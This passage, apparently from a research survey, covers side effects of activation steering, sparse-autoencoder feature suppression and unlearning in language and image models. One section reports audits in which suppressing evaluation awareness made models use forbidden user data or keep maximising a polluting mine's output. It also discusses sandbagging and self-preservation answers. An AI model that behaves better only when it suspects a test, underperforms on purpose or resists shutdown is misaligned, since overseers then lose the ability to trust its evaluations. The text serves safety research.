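Here $\mathbf{r}$ is a direction of length 1, and Li and Kasneci restore the vector's original length after the subtraction. They learn $\mathbf{r}$ by training instead of using the model's known refusal direction, which would be the obvious choice because a vector's overlap with it predicts the loss of safety. They train it to keep refusals of harmful requests at least as likely as in the unsteered model, provided that the vector still produces its intended behaviour and refusals of harmless requests do not rise.

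The researchers measured how often harmful requests succeeded under seven conditions, which included plain requests and several kinds of jailbreak. Three of the jailbreak kinds were not used in training. The table gives the average success rate across all conditions and the three behaviours.

| Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
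| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction eliminated most or all of the damage. On average, the vectors kept 88% of their intended effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. For these behaviours, then, a vector of the same length can produce the intended change largely without the loss of safety.

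Some side effects remain. In Llama's worst case, 8.3% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 4.7% without steering. The larger Qwen model kept only about 75% of the intended effect when steered towards a behaviour. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose by up to 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered level. When Li and Kasneci removed the two limits for one Llama vector, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points and the intended behaviour disappeared.

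In both Qwen models, harmful requests succeeded less often with the corrected vectors than without steering. This is welcome but still an off-target effect, because someone steering for self-awareness is not trying to increase refusals. Li and Kasneci's main tests covered only harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones and the behaviour being steered, so they could have missed other side effects of the correction. The same procedure could be applied to a feature's decoder direction, since that is also a vector, but they did not try this.

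### Audits that suppress the sense of being tested

Developers test models for misconduct in staged situations, but a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that rates of such awareness are significant and that the model does not always voice it. One response is to suppress the model's internal signs of awareness and see whether its behaviour gets worse, but any side effect of the suppression introduces error into the audit.

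Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes an audit in which researchers steered the model's activations. According to Hua's summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they used dictionary features related to evaluations and directions derived from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario is fictional or that it is real. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

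Suppressing a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" changed a model's behaviour in two scenarios. In one, the model had to train a content filter and had access to real user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In the other, the model managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages. It normally said that the situation looked like a test and refused to take part, but with the feature suppressed it carried on maximising production.

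To check these results, Anthropic compared the steered model with the unsteered one in the same scenarios, relying on totals because single conversations vary by chance. No experiment raised misconduct above the rate for either of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

In the most informative check, the researchers used no steering and sampled ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of 100 staged prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the natural activity of four awareness features predicted misconduct weakly but better than chance. This is evidence that the features play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, though probably a small one.

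Side effects of steering could mislead an auditor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of staged scenarios, and in 10% when the auditor suppresses its awareness of being tested. The auditor might conclude that the model would misbehave 10% of the time in real use. But if the steering also weakened the model's caution, and this alone added 6 points, the true figure would be 4%. Steering could also hide misconduct that would occur in real use, by making the model refuse more often or leaving it too confused to carry out a plan.

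The first error is plausible for a feature that responds to suspicious content, since suppressing it might make a model less wary of dubious instructions whether or not the model suspects a test. In the user-data scenario, the unsteered model's quoted reasons for leaving the data alone were the warning label, missing consent, privacy and legal risk, and it did not mention a test. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may work by reminding the model of its ethical principles.

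Steering with unrelated features at a similar strength can help show whether an effect is specific to a feature's concept. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that steering with evaluation-related features in Llama 3.3 70B could partly expose sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In a LessWrong post, *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, this method also recovered some hidden ability. But features for expertise and truthfulness worked about as well, and so, for no clear reason, did one for Japanese emoticons. According to the post, the steering may simply have added noise. The emoticon result therefore weakens the evidence that awareness of the test was making the model underperform.

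Another check is to steer in both directions, because suppression alone can miss an effect. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness in a 49-billion-parameter Llama model barely changed its rate of self-preserving answers, but steering towards awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. There may have been little awareness to suppress, since the unsteered model used words associated with it in only 0.8% of responses.

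The kind of misconduct that increases can also help identify the cause. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing evaluation awareness made the model more cooperative with human misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The model may refuse misuse partly because it suspects a test, or the steering vectors may have weakened refusal directly, as Li and Kasneci's original vectors did. An auditor could distinguish the two by removing the refusal-weakening part of each vector and repeating the audit. If awareness stayed low but cooperation with misuse returned to normal, the increase in the first audit was mostly a side effect of weakened refusal.

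## Removing knowledge from language models and damage to related knowledge

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and a jailbreak can bring that knowledge out. Researchers use *unlearning* to try to remove this knowledge. They choose a *forget set*, the material the model should lose, and a *retain set*, the material it should keep. Ideally, the result would match a model trained without the forget set, but retraining a large model for every unlearning request takes too much compute.

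### Hazardous and ordinary biology

Much of the work on removing dangerous knowledge uses WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions. Its biology part has 1,273 questions on topics such as bioterrorism, genetics and viruses with pandemic potential. It is fairly easy to remove this material without damaging a model's knowledge of geography, but much harder to preserve its knowledge of ordinary biology, because hazardous biology builds on it. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, give the example of a model that loses knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible and also gets worse at explaining how the immune system responds to viral infections.

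Some of this damage may be unavoidable. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) cites the observation that a model can rebuild a removed capability from fragments of harmless knowledge. Removing the capability completely would therefore require removing some of that harmless knowledge too.

### The first test with dictionary features

Farrell and colleagues' 2024 experiment with the evolution feature was part of an early attempt to remove hazardous biology knowledge from language models with a sparse autoencoder. They used two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, and kept only the WMDP questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This filter, which almost certainly excluded lucky guesses, left 172 questions for Gemma 2B.

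To choose features, they counted how often each one was active on text about bioweapons and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active on more than a small share (such as 1%) of WikiText tokens and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the bioweapons text. This filter removes features that are important for general text. It would probably keep a feature for viruses or immunity, which is rarely active on WikiText but matters for ordinary biology.

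Clamping the evolution feature alone to a negative value could remove the answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model then got the question wrong in 19 of the 24 orders of the answer choices. This looks like complete forgetting, since guessing would give about 18 wrong answers. For other features and questions, the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24. Accuracy on unrelated subjects did not drop until the clamp went below −30. When Farrell and colleagues clamped randomly chosen features that were active on the same question, some had no effect and others removed the answer with large side effects.

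Zeroing the evolution feature had failed, perhaps because other features for the same concept stayed active, so the unlearning depended on pushing the feature to negative values. That push might work by disrupting the model whenever the text is about biology. To test this, Farrell and colleagues still intervened when the chosen features were active, but pushed along the decoder directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more general damage, so the specific directions mattered. In Gemma 2B, random directions worked about as well as the real ones, which suggests that the chosen features mainly determined when the model was disrupted.

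They also compared their method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes the model's weights so that its activations on the forget set move towards a random direction, while those on the retain set stay the same. In Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 to 50 features could remove about as much hazardous knowledge as RMU. Clamping damaged the model's answers on other subjects more than RMU did, but damaged its prediction of ordinary web text less.

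Farrell and colleagues chose US history, geography, computer science and human ageing as the other subjects because they have little to do with biology. The results therefore show how far the damage spread to distant knowledge, but not how it affected ordinary biology.

### Guardrails that check the input first

Farrell and colleagues' clamp acts on any token where a chosen feature is active, even if the rest of the text is harmless. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a check on the whole input, calculating

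$$\rho(x)=\frac{\text{tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active}}{\text{all tokens in the input}}$$

The method intervenes only if $\rho(x)$ is higher than it is for 95% of the texts in the retain set. It then clamps every chosen feature to a large negative value on every token.

Suppose the threshold is 30%. A history essay that mentions smallpox twice in 200 tokens has a $\rho$ of about 1%, so the model processes it normally. A school question about vaccines might have a $\rho$ of 40%, so the clamp would apply to every token in the question, including those that Farrell and colleagues' method would leave unclamped.

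With this guardrail, Gemma 2 2B kept 29.6% of its correct answers on hazardous biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It kept 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with Farrell and colleagues' method. All three methods preserved about 99% of its correct answers on other subjects. Without the check, strongly clamping the same features lowered accuracy on those subjects.

But these were the same four subjects that Farrell and colleagues had used, so the test could not show whether the guardrail also blocks ordinary biology. This is a particular concern for one variant that needs no forget set, because Muhamed and colleagues chose its 20 features by searching feature descriptions for "Biology", which does not distinguish hazardous from harmless biology. The variant outperformed both RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method.

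A test on Harry Potter is more informative about nearby knowledge. The model had to forget the novels but retain knowledge of a fan wiki about them. Its score for knowledge of the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the wiki rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The method set its threshold using the retain set, so it had closely related text to help separate what to forget from what to keep. For hazardous biology, the retain set was WikiText, which gives much less information about the boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology.

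### Using features to guide changes to the weights

CRISP, a method from Ashuach and colleagues, selects features that are much more active on abstracts about expert-level virology than on abstracts about general biology. It then fine-tunes the model to keep those features inactive on the virology text while preserving its activations on the general biology text. This fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the model's weights.

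This study scored ordinary biology separately, which the two earlier studies did not. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and includes ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), another fine-tuning method.

| Accuracy (%) | Hazardous biology | School and college biology | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
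| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |

RMU lowered the model's score by 9 points in ordinary biology but by less than 2 points on MMLU as a whole, so most of the damage did not show in the overall score. CRISP lowered the biology score by less than 3 points but had a larger effect on writing. For prompts about biological concepts, fluency on a scale from 0 to 2 fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU.

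Unlearning did not always damage related subjects. When the same model unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, its accuracy in school and college computer science changed by at most one point with any of the three methods.

Among the features that CRISP selected in Gemma 2 2B, one was labeled as relating to flowers and another to financial crises. The flower feature was also active on text about viral replication, and the financial feature on text about poisoning and terrorism. Clamping either feature wherever it is active could affect text about flowers or finance. CRISP reduces this risk by suppressing the features only on the target text.

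### Features trained to single out the target

A privacy request can cover a narrower topic than "hazardous biology", such as when one person asks a developer to remove information about them. TOFU simulates this with invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about the authors, then try to make it forget some of the authors. The same process generated every author, so the retained authors closely resemble the ones to be forgotten.

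In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) weakened the features most specific to each author the model was meant to forget. They measured selectivity as the rise in the model's loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 features, selectivity rose from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large, but fell from 2.3 to 2.0 in GPT-2 Small.

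Leask and colleagues had earlier found that removal tended to become less selective in larger dictionaries, possibly because they removed at most 50 features, whereas Hatua and colleagues weakened up to 500. Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help when the forget and retain sets activate fewer of the same features. Reduced overlap can't fully explain this benefit, because in Llama selectivity rose between the 4,000- and 16,000-feature dictionaries even though overlap among the most relevant features also rose, from 0.91 to 0.95.

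In September 2026, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argued that ordinary training gives a dictionary little reason to isolate a narrow target. Let $E_j$ be the average squared length of concept $j$'s contribution to the activation vector, and $C_j$ the share of it that the dictionary captures. If the concepts' contributions and their reconstruction errors are uncorrelated, the reconstruction loss is

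$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j)$$

In a Qwen model, the three largest components of the background activations were about 329 times as large as the three largest components of what remained of the forget set after those background components were removed. By this estimate, reconstructing the background 0.3% better lowers the loss as much as capturing the entire target.

SCALPEL rewrites the material about each author in many ways and adds a contrastive term to the autoencoder's training. This term trains the autoencoder to give all versions similar feature activations that differ from those on retained authors and Wikipedia text. One version of the autoencoder also separates features for shared content from features for the targets, and only the target features can be suppressed. For the best five features per author, average activation on the author was 1.9 times the background level in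 an ordinary autoencoder, 4.0 times in a contrastive one, and 24.5 times in the version with separate blocks of features.

The next table gives the average probability of correct answers on retained and held-out questions minus the probability on the forget set. These are the best results from a search over settings, so they somewhat overstate how well each method performs.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
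|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive autoencoder | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| Contrastive, two blocks | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

With contrastive training, features performed as well as RMU. The two-block version did no better than the simpler one, although its features were about six times as selective. This may be partly because the selectivity score ignores a feature's decoder direction, so two features with the same score can have different effects. Several of the authors targeted for removal also shared features, and Zehavi and colleagues warn that removing a shared feature for one author could affect another.

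### Paris and Madrid

Most unlearning methods change the model's weights directly, without using a dictionary of features, so their side effects may differ in size from those of suppressing a feature. But researchers have studied the damage unlearning does to related knowledge in more detail.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, estimated that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. The figure is the cosine similarity between the weight changes that would unlearn each fact, not a measured fall in the probability of "Madrid". If the two changes are equally large, a small step that unlearns the first fact has about 84% as much effect on the second.

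One explanation for the overlap is that a model can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" in several ways. It can lose the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Losing either of the last two affects answers about Spain's capital as much as France's.

The arithmetic of training shows where this comes from. The change to a weight matrix is the product of the activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ entering it and the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ coming back from the output. For a single token, the cosine between the changes for two facts is therefore

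$$\cos(\mathbf{a}_1,\mathbf{a}_2)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{g}_1,\mathbf{g}_2)$$

Neither factor can exceed 1, so a product of 0.84 requires both to be at least 0.84. Just before the answer, the activations for France and Spain are nearly the same because they mostly represent what the two sentences share. Sondej and Yang think unlearning hazardous biology probably disrupts many harmless biological concepts in the same way.

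### Why closer knowledge suffers more

In *What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026), Xu, Qu and colleagues measured how far each item in the retain set was from the forget set in the model's activations, then compared the model's answers before and after unlearning. Answers to items closer to the forget set lost more of their word overlap with the original answers.

The proposed cause comes from Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, who studied simple mathematical models and image classifiers. Suppose a linear model's prediction for an example $\mathbf{x}$ is $\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on a forgotten example $\mathbf{x}_f$, adds some multiple $c$ of $\mathbf{x}_f$ to $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. The prediction for a retained example $\mathbf{x}_q$ then changes by

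$$c\;\mathbf{x}_f\cdot\mathbf{x}_q$$

This has the same form as the effect of steering one feature on the reading of another. The average extra squared error on a retained example is roughly proportional to the square of the inner product between its vector and the forgotten example's vector. If the vectors have length 1, a retained example with a cosine of 0.8 to the forgotten one has 16 times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.2.

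The damage also depends on what the method trains the model to output instead. A model retrained without an example would still make a sensible prediction for it, based on similar examples. Training the model towards random labels conflicts with that prediction and worsens its predictions for the similar examples too. Further training on the retain set can repair predictions for the examples in that set, but in Dolgova and Stich's analysis it does not fully repair those for other examples nearby.

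They measured damage against a model retrained without the forget set, which separates needless damage from losses that any removal would cause. Xu and colleagues measured it against the original model, so some of the loss they found near the forget set could be unavoidable. The similar activations for France and Spain fit the same mechanism well, but it is unproven that this mechanism explains the pattern in language models.

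Xu and colleagues tried to protect neighbouring facts, which may be the most vulnerable, by sampling the nearest retained items more often during unlearning. This raised the score on neighbouring facts by about 6 points with each of two training algorithms. The table gives the results for one of these algorithms on Llama 3 8B, alongside two earlier methods. The first two columns measure how much of the correct answer the model still produces.

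| Method | Forgotten facts | Neighbouring facts | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Negative preference optimization | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 23.7 | 67.7 | 63.5 |

RULE lowered the model's score on neighbouring facts by 26 points but did not lower its MMLU score. An average over a broad retain set can miss this damage because few questions in that set are close to the forget set.

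Rinberg and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with distance from the removed topic, instead of reporting a single average. They retrieved Wikipedia articles related to topics in the WMDP biology questions and generated about 353,000 questions at different distances in meaning from those topics. They then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, each of which had shown little loss on MMLU in earlier work. Accuracy fell most near the target with every method. With ELM it recovered smoothly as distance increased, but with GradDiff and TAR it stayed low even on distant topics. ELM's curves of accuracy against distance were nearly identical in four model families, so the spread of damage seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

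### Hidden or removed

Suppressing features doesn't remove knowledge, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Farrell and colleagues, Hatua and colleagues, and Zehavi and colleagues all acknowledge this. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the suppression, so the approach suits models that people can reach only through a developer's servers. Side effects, such as the loss of ordinary biology knowledge, also disappear when the suppression is switched off.

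Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned models on the WMDP biology questions, accuracy rose gradually in a model with their guardrail, but a model treated with RMU relearned the material quickly and ended up more accurate than the original model after the same fine-tuning.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that the eight methods lowered performance on WMDP questions much more than on other questions about the same topics. They conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. Another possible reason is that the other questions, drawn from Wikipedia, are less hazardous, in which case a smaller drop is partly what a developer would want.

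A fact's connections to other facts affect whether it survives unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that, before unlearning, models recalled facts better when those facts had many strong connections to others. This correlation was weaker but still positive after a method that overrides the model's answers, which suggests that the underlying knowledge remained. After gradient ascent, the correlation became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, so more connected facts were less likely to survive.

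Sondej and Yang found that damage to other knowledge also predicts whether forgetting will last. In each of 50 unlearning runs, they marked the point where the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They then fine-tuned each model on different facts from the same field. This restored much of what the model had forgotten after that point, but not what it had forgotten earlier. They attribute the later forgetting to damage to general representations, such as the meaning of "capital". Any text from the same field uses those representations, so training on it repairs them and restores the forgotten facts.

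They therefore remove the components that many texts share from the activations and gradients before calculating each weight change. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, measured after fine-tuning attacks, by over 30 times as much as the best earlier method they tested, and caused about a thirtieth of the general disruption. They measured disruption as the loss on WikiText, so the result does not show how much ordinary biology the model kept.

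## Erasing concepts from image generators and damage to similar concepts

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. In the model's *cross-attention* layers, each position in the unfinished picture draws on those vectors, so the word "dog" can shape the patch where the dog appears. Developers can try to erase a concept from the prompt or its encoding, from the model's weights, or from the activations while the picture forms. Suppressing dictionary features is one way to do the last.

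Image generators are well suited to studying side effects because researchers can list related concepts in advance, generate a picture of each, and use a classifier to check whether the picture shows the right thing. It is much harder to check whether a language model has kept its knowledge of ordinary biology.

### Cups and wine glasses

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) groups 79 everyday objects under 11 broader classes, such as vehicles. Below each object are 63 more specific versions that vary in size, colour and material, such as "small red car". Erasing "car" should remove red cars too, but leave buses and forks alone. The paper tests six methods on Stable Diffusion, all of which alter the model's weights or add small trained modules, and none of which uses a dictionary.

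The table shows how often a CLIP-based classifier found the requested object after four of these methods had erased "cup". The last column gives the average for all retained concepts across all the study's experiments, not just those that erased "cup".

| Accuracy (%) | Cup | Wine glass | Average retained concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 9.9 | 47.4 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 8.2 | 45.1 | 57.6 |
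| MACE | 9.6 | 43.3 | 55.5 |
| SPM | 9.6 | 41.5 | 53.3 |

"Wine glass" lost more points than the average retained concept, which itself lost 25 to 39. More than half of the damage to "wine glass" may therefore have little to do with its similarity to "cup".

Saha and colleagues found that, with all six methods, accuracy on retained concepts was lowest near the erased concept and rose with distance. This was true whether they measured closeness by the cosine similarity between the text encodings of two concepts or by the number of attributes that differ between two prompts. For example, models with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair. Erasure also damaged some distant concepts. After "large bed" was erased, models had trouble drawing a red clock.

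Erasing a broad class, by contrast, often failed to remove its members. After "vehicle" was erased, more than 90% of the images generated from prompts for cars, bicycles and other specific vehicles still showed a vehicle. Erasure also moved attributes to the wrong object, as when a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. When a prompt paired an erased object with a retained one, the retained object took on the erased object's attribute in 52% to 61% of cases, up from 35% in the original model.

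### SAeUron and its confusion of dogs and cats

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, erased concepts by suppressing autoencoder features. They used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 artistic styles that includes classifiers and a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on those objects and styles. They trained one autoencoder for objects and another for styles, each on the output of a single cross-attention block. This output is a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, and the autoencoder treats each vector as a separate example.

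To find the features for a concept $c$, they compare each feature's share of all activation on pictures of $c$ with its share on other pictures:

$$\mathrm{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation at a given denoising step. The method multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number wherever they are more active than usual, and adds back the reconstruction error.

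This worked very well for styles. The classifier failed to recognise the erased style in 96.8% of pictures, while it still recognised other styles in 98.7% and the objects in 98.1%. Objects were harder, and dogs and cats are a known case of confusion. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAeUron's most active feature was the same for both animals at 10 of the denoising steps. Suppressing that feature to erase dogs would also affect cats.

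The selection score may contribute to this problem because it averages over all the other concepts. Suppose a feature accounts for 4% of activation on pictures of dogs, 4% on pictures of cats and none on the other 18 objects. Its average share on pictures without dogs is 4%/19, or about 0.2%, so it scores 3.8%. A feature with the same share on dogs but none on cats would score 4%. Being shared with one close neighbour therefore barely lowers a feature's score.

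### Training a dictionary with concept labels

SAEmnesia and SAEParate both use concept labels, taken from the prompts, to train the autoencoder itself.

**SAEmnesia** starts from an ordinary trained dictionary and assigns each concept to the feature with the highest score. It then trains that feature to be active whenever its concept is present, so erasing the concept means suppressing only one feature. Another term in the loss penalises correlations between object features and style features, but not between two objects. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts within a group still interfere. In their main version, dogs and cats still had the same most active feature at 10 steps. Three other versions removed this overlap, but two damaged styles badly and the third erased only 67% of targets.

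**SAEParate**, from Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, lets a concept use several features but trains different concepts to have different patterns of activation. For two pictures $i$ and $j$ of the same concept, the added loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_k/\tau)}$$

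where $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the picture's vector of feature activations, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a constant. A cat whose activations resemble a dog's makes the denominator much larger, because the exponential gives the most similar pictures the most weight. Training therefore penalises the overlap that SAeUron's score averages away. SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra layer, while the decoder stays linear.

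The next table gives results for erasing one object at a time on UnlearnCanvas. The three sets of scores for SAeUron come from the three papers.

| Method | What it changes | Target erased (%) | Other objects kept (%) | Styles kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, original paper | Features | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
| SAeUron, SAEmnesia paper | Features | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| SAeUron, SAEParate paper | Features | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
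| SAEmnesia | Features | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| SAEParate | Features | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 |
| SalUn | Weights | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SPM | Added modules | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| UCE | Weights | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SEOT | Prompt encoding | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 |

SAeUron's three results seem to reflect one trade-off, since the more it erased, the less it retained. Both newer methods erased more than any of the three. Whether they also retained more depends on which SAeUron result they are compared with. SAEParate retained about as much as the SAeUron result that erased the least, but erased 16 points more. SalUn, which edits weights, retained the most overall, so these results don't show that dictionary features are safer for erasing single objects.

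Retention scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. In Saha and colleagues' tests, UCE had the highest retention of any method and SPM had the lowest. On this benchmark, UCE had the lowest retention, and SPM kept 91% of other objects.

The advantage of separating concepts is clearer when the target overlaps with concepts the model should keep. In one test the target was a combination such as "dogs in cartoon style", so the model had to keep cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles. SAEParate erased 94% of such targets and kept 93% of pictures that shared only the style and 92% of those that shared only the object. SAeUron erased 63% of targets and kept 17% of the pictures that shared only the style and 76% of those that shared only the object. SalUn, the best of the older methods on average, erased 42% of targets. SAEmnesia was not designed for this task, and when Kim and colleagues adapted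 it, it kept only 11% of pictures that shared the object.

In another test, the target was the golden retriever and the concepts to keep were 13 other dog breeds. The labels marked pictures only as "forget" or "retain", without naming the other breeds.

| Method | Golden retrievers erased (%) | Other breeds kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 75.0 | 33.1 |
| TRUST (edits weights) | 100.0 | 68.8 |
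| SAEParate | 100.0 | 77.2 |

Each comparison between SAeUron and SAEParate used the same image model for both methods and changed only the dictionary and its suppression settings. Most of SAeUron's damage to cartoon flowers and other dog breeds therefore came from its dictionary, not from links between concepts in the image model. The remaining loss of almost a quarter of the other breeds could come from either.

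Labels help much less with concepts that nobody listed in advance. When Kim and colleagues trained SAEParate on half of the styles, it erased 97% of those styles but only 73% of the unseen ones, and retention among the unseen styles was 68%. In a similar test, SAEmnesia erased 53% of unseen styles, barely more than SAeUron's 51%.

### CARE: keeping what neighbours share

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, tried to protect close concepts without a dictionary or any training. Their method, CARE, builds on AdaVD, which edits the *value vectors* that cross-attention passes from the prompt to the picture. AdaVD removes the part of each value vector that lies along the target's own vector $\mathbf{t}$. For Snoopy, that vector probably includes much that all cartoon characters share. CARE therefore collects the vectors of $M$ concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix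 $B$, and removes the part along a different direction:

$$\mathbf{d}=\Big(\tfrac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}\mathbf{t}$$

The inverse shrinks any component of $\mathbf{t}$ that is common among the retained concepts. A smaller $\gamma$ protects those concepts more, while a very large $\gamma$ reduces the method to AdaVD.

For example, suppose Snoopy's vector is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "cartoon" and one for "Snoopy", and every retained concept lies along the "cartoon" vector. With $\gamma=0.2$, $\mathbf{d}$ has a component of 1/1.2 (about 0.83) along "cartoon" and 1/0.2 = 5 along "Snoopy". At full strength, AdaVD would remove half of the "cartoon" component from a retained character, while CARE would remove about 3%. CARE would also leave about 81% of the "cartoon" component in Snoopy's own vector, so the model might draw a different cartoon character instead.

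Erasing Snoopy with CARE changed pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators less than erasing him with AdaVD did, as measured by FID, a distance between two sets of pictures. For Mickey, the FID was 4.43 with CARE and 5.72 with AdaVD. It was 59.58 with negative prompting, which tells the model what to avoid without changing its weights.

Erasure was less reliable when several characters were removed at once. The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches the erased character's name, so a lower score means better erasure.

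| Characters erased | Method | Snoopy | Mickey Mouse | SpongeBob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.51 | 26.57 | 27.43 |
| Snoopy | AdaVD | 20.28 | – | – |
| Snoopy | CARE | 19.42 | – | – |
| Snoopy and Mickey | AdaVD | 20.29 | 19.93 | – |
| Snoopy and Mickey | CARE | 19.45 | 22.55 | – |
| All three | AdaVD | 19.39 | 19.73 | 20.34 |
| All three | CARE | 19.45 | 22.56 | 18.40 |

CARE lowered Mickey's score only about 60% as much as AdaVD did, though CARE's erasure of Snoopy hardly changed as the list of concepts to erase grew. The comparison does not include erasing Mickey alone, so Mickey may be hard for CARE to erase even on its own.

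Protecting concepts too similar to the target can also weaken erasure, because if they contain most of what identifies the target, protecting them preserves the target too. When Upman and colleagues erased the actor Bruce Lee while protecting related identities, his CLIP score was 22.88, compared with 17.19 when they protected a set chosen without regard to the target (a lower score means stronger erasure). When they set $\gamma$ to 0.1 or less, the score was about 30, almost the same as with no erasure.

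### Longer lists of concepts

Erasing more concepts usually does more damage to the rest. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard to avoid when editing weights. The method allows only changes to a weight matrix that have no effect when applied to the encodings of retained concepts. If those encodings have $d$ dimensions and the retained concepts span $r$ of them, only $d-r$ dimensions are left for the edit. Each independent concept added to the retained set removes one more dimension. *SPEED* therefore protects only the concepts that the erasure would disturb most, along with slight variations of them.

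Researchers erased 10, 50 and then 100 celebrities and tested recognition of 100 others, which was 89.7% before any erasure. With SPEED, recognition fell to 89.1%, 88.5% and 85.5%. With UCE, which only balances erasure against preservation, it fell to 71.2%, 31.9% and 20.9%. SPEED's erasure also weakened slightly, as recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 1.8% to 5.9%.

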